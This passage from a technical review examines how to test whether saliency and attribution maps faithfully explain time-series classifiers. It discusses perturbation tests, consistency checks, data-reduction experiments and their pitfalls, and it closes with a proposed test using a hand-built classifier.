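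AMEE's ten synthetic data sets are single-channel versions of data sets from this benchmark. The informative stretch covers either 15 or 5 of the 50 time-stamps. Nguyen and colleagues compared each map with this stretch using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. MrSEQL's maps scored between 0.43 and 0.61 on the longer stretch, where random maps scored 0.36, and between 0.16 and 0.34 on the shorter one, where random maps scored 0.21. MrSEQL's maps beat the random maps on eight of the ten data sets.

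These data are a poor match for MrSEQL. Its shortest windows normally have 16 values, so every window that covers part of the planted stretch also includes values outside it, and those values affect the letters. A faithful map could therefore colour some values outside the stretch and score lower.

The data suit a very different kind of classifier, a Ridge classifier on raw values, which can represent a constant shift at a fixed place. Its weights gave the best map, apart from the correct answer, on eight of the ten synthetic data sets, but averaged only 0.39 on the 15 real ones. Serramazza and colleagues found the same problem in 2023 with multichannel data from this benchmark. Ridge did particularly well even though it ignores the order of the values, and they concluded that these popular data sets were unsuitable for time series analysis.

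In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) designed a harder problem of the same kind as the FreqSum data on which Pandey and colleagues tested TimeSliver. In their problem, the class depends on the frequencies of two short waves, so it can't be inferred from an average level.

They also made the network that produced the map serve as its own referee. To keep disturbed series from looking unfamiliar, they trained each network with random damage from the start, overwriting up to 80% of a series with noise in blocks of one to seven values. They then overwrote the highest-ranked values in the same way and measured the relative fall in the network's output for the class:

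S̃ = (S(original) − S(disturbed)) / S(original)

The table gives the area under the curve of this fall on the synthetic data. A larger area means the map identified more important values. The LSTM is a network that processes a series step by step.

| Network | Shapley value sampling | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.554 | 0.480 | 0.291 | 0.302 |
| Convolutional | 0.757 | 0.659 | 0.335 | 0.312 |
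| Transformer | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.362 | 0.407 |

Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, but KernelSHAP did about as well as guessing. The data had six channels of 500 values, so KernelSHAP had to fit a linear model with 3,000 separate inputs, probably from too few samples. The theory behind an attribution method therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular map is accurate.

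Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the size of an attribution matched its effect, and found that across the methods it did not. A value with an attribution of 0.1 usually mattered more than one with 0.05, but it did not necessarily account for a tenth of a score of 1. The colours on a map of attributions projected back to time-stamps probably call for the same caution, even when BORF has rescaled the attributions to add up to the right total.

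### Does the map move with the series?

If a classifier treats a shape the same way in two places in a recording, a saliency map should highlight the shape equally in both. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series*, placed each series from five data sets at the start, middle or end of a longer recording with three additional channels, and filled the rest with noise. They trained neural networks on all three versions and compared how the saliency maps ranked the values of the original series.

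The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For integrated gradients on TwoLeadECG, a set of heartbeats, τ was 0.95 with an LSTM, 0.32 with a transformer and 0.13 with a temporal convolutional network. Across all data sets and three attribution methods, τ never exceeded 0.48 for the transformer or the temporal convolutional network.

The LSTM's agreement doesn't show that its maps were correct, because they mostly marked the last time-stamps regardless of where the series was. On a power demand data set, one method's maps had a τ of 0.94 but placed 4% or less of their highest-ranked values inside the real series.

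Low agreement is hard to interpret too, since the network itself may use different evidence at different positions. In a second test, Balestra and colleagues swapped the channel containing the series with a noise channel and trained new networks, so some of the changes in the maps may reflect differences between the networks.

They did not test classifiers that count words. These should do well in the first test by design, because a window produces the same SAX word wherever it occurs. The noise could still produce extra matches, though, and MrSEQL would then give each match a smaller share of the coefficient. Passing would show that the software moves the colour correctly, which is a much weaker result than showing that the coloured time-stamps matter to the classification.

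### Keeping only the highlighted part

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, July 2026) presents drXAI, a method that keeps only the time-stamps or channels with high attributions and trains new classifiers on them. The method is meant to save memory and time, but it also tests the attribution maps indirectly.

It trains Hydra and explains its predictions on part of the training set with SHAP or occlusion. For long single-channel series, it groups the time-stamps into 20 equal windows and averages the attributions across the series. It then keeps the windows that rank highly by both signed and absolute attribution. SHAP and occlusion explain the predictions directly in terms of the raw input, rather than by mapping Hydra's features back to time-stamps.

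In a synthetic problem with 20,000 time-stamps, two waves lie at random places in the first half, and the second half is irrelevant. The table shows how much of the first half each version kept, and the mean accuracy of three new kinds of classifier. None of these versions kept any of the second half.

| Attribution method and replacement values | Informative time-stamps kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
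| SHAP, average of the class averages | 10,000 | 88.2% |
| Occlusion, average of the class averages | 9,000 | 85.0% |
| Occlusion, zeros | 6,000 | 80.1% |
| SHAP, zeros | 3,000 | 60.8% |

On real data, Serramazza and colleagues report that drXAI removes 80% to 90% of the data at comparable accuracy, but results vary by dataset. With MultiRocket and Hydra combined, a tenth of each whale recording gave 63.8% accuracy, against 63.7% for the full recordings. On mosquito sounds, a tenth gave 77.1%, against 88.5%. On city sounds, the 20% of time-stamps selected using SHAP with zeros gave 73.1%, while a random 20% gave 73.2%.

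Good accuracy after such a cut shows that the remaining part contains enough information for a new classifier, but not that Hydra used that part. Turbé and colleagues make this objection to retraining in general, because a model trained on altered data need not rely on the same features as the original model. The problem is worse when the evidence is redundant. If a steady hum identifies a recording, almost any tenth of the recording is enough to classify it, so a poor map can pass the test as easily as a good one.

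### Unrealistic series and unlucky replacements

A classifier can also fail just because a disturbed series is unlike its training data. Turbé and colleagues address this by training on randomly damaged series, which works for a network built with the test in mind. It does not help someone checking a finished MrSEQL or WEASEL model, because retraining on damaged series would change the model's words and weights. Replacing part of the series with a stretch from a real one is more practical, though the joins can still create new words.

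The result can also depend on the replacement values. On the hardest of AMEE's synthetic data sets, the correct map ranked sixth of ten when the only replacement was the average at each time-stamp, and first when all four disturbances were used. SAX adds another difficulty, because averaging GunPoint's two classes leaves a smaller version of the bump where the actor draws the gun, and a short window may turn both bumps into the same word.

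*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) shows that a replacement can work for one class and fail for another. In GunPoint, for example, flattening the bump in a Gun series can make it look like a Point series, but flattening the same stretch of a Point series leaves it looking like Point. A correct map of the Point series would then score badly on the test.

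One faithfulness score is the average gap between two curves of the predicted probability, one from disturbing the lowest-ranked time-stamps first and one from disturbing the highest-ranked first. If the score is 1 for one class and 0 for another, equally common class, the average is 0.5, which looks like moderate success. Baer and colleagues subtract half the difference between the classes, which lowers the score to 0. In their tests on four UCR data sets, the replacement values that worked best overall often had the largest differences between classes. Using several kinds of replacement, as AMEE does, reduces the risk of an unlucky choice, but only separate results for each class would reveal these differences.

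### Removing time-stamps cannot test a rhythm

The test fails more completely on a wave that runs through the whole series, for the same reason that occlusion does. Setting any block of whole cycles that makes up a tenth of the series to zero leaves the wave's Fourier coefficient at 90% of its strength. A map that correctly gives every time-stamp equal importance therefore scores about zero, because disturbing the highest-ranked time-stamps does no more damage than disturbing the lowest-ranked ones.

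The 2021 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on TimeSeries Data* had already noted that disturbance tests do not evaluate trends or patterns. If users know what kind of feature matters, *What about the Latent Space?* recommends avoiding this problem by extracting those features first, training the classifier on them and studying their attributions instead of those of the raw values.

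A tester can also remove the frequency itself, but the results for time and frequency are hard to compare, as Vielhaben and colleagues cautioned about their own removal test. A safer test compares each removal with a control of the same kind, such as removing an equally strong wave that the classifier ignores.

### A test that would settle the matter

For mapped-back features, the cleanest test would use a classifier whose reasons are known because someone wrote them down. It could work as follows:

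1. Generate noisy series, some with a short shape at a random place, some with a rhythm throughout, and some with both. Add a second shape that also identifies the class.
2. Build a linear classifier by hand. Give one weight to the count of a SAX word that the first shape produces and another to the strength of the rhythm. Give the second shape no weight.
3. Make the mapped-back map, a frequency map and a SHAP map of the raw series.
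4. Replace the first shape with a stretch of ordinary noise, and check that the word has gone and the strength of the rhythm has barely changed. In another copy, filter out the rhythm and check that the word count is the same.
5. Compare the change in the classifier's score with the change that each map predicts. As controls, remove the second shape and an irrelevant wave, and shift each map along the series.

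Suppose the shape contributes 0.6 to the score and the rhythm 0.4. A faithful explanation should predict a fall of 0.6 in the first copy and 0.4 in the second. A map that shows only SAX words, as MrSEQL's do, could predict the first fall but not the second. A map that marked the second shape would be informative but not faithful, because it would show a real pattern in the data that the classifier doesn't use.

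The same set-up could test the mapping rules by removing one of three copies of the shape and checking which maps correctly predict the change in the score. This could be done first with a classifier that uses raw counts, then with one that uses only whether the shape is present.

No published study appears to have run the whole test, though several have run parts of it. Kechris and colleagues built a frequency classifier by hand, but it used no symbolic words. Rezaei and colleagues planted both shapes and rhythms, but their networks had to learn them and often relied on only one. AMEE tested real explanations mapped back to time-stamps on data with planted evidence. However, that evidence was a shift in level at a fixed place, the classifier could use anything it found, and AMEE disturbed the series only in the time domain.
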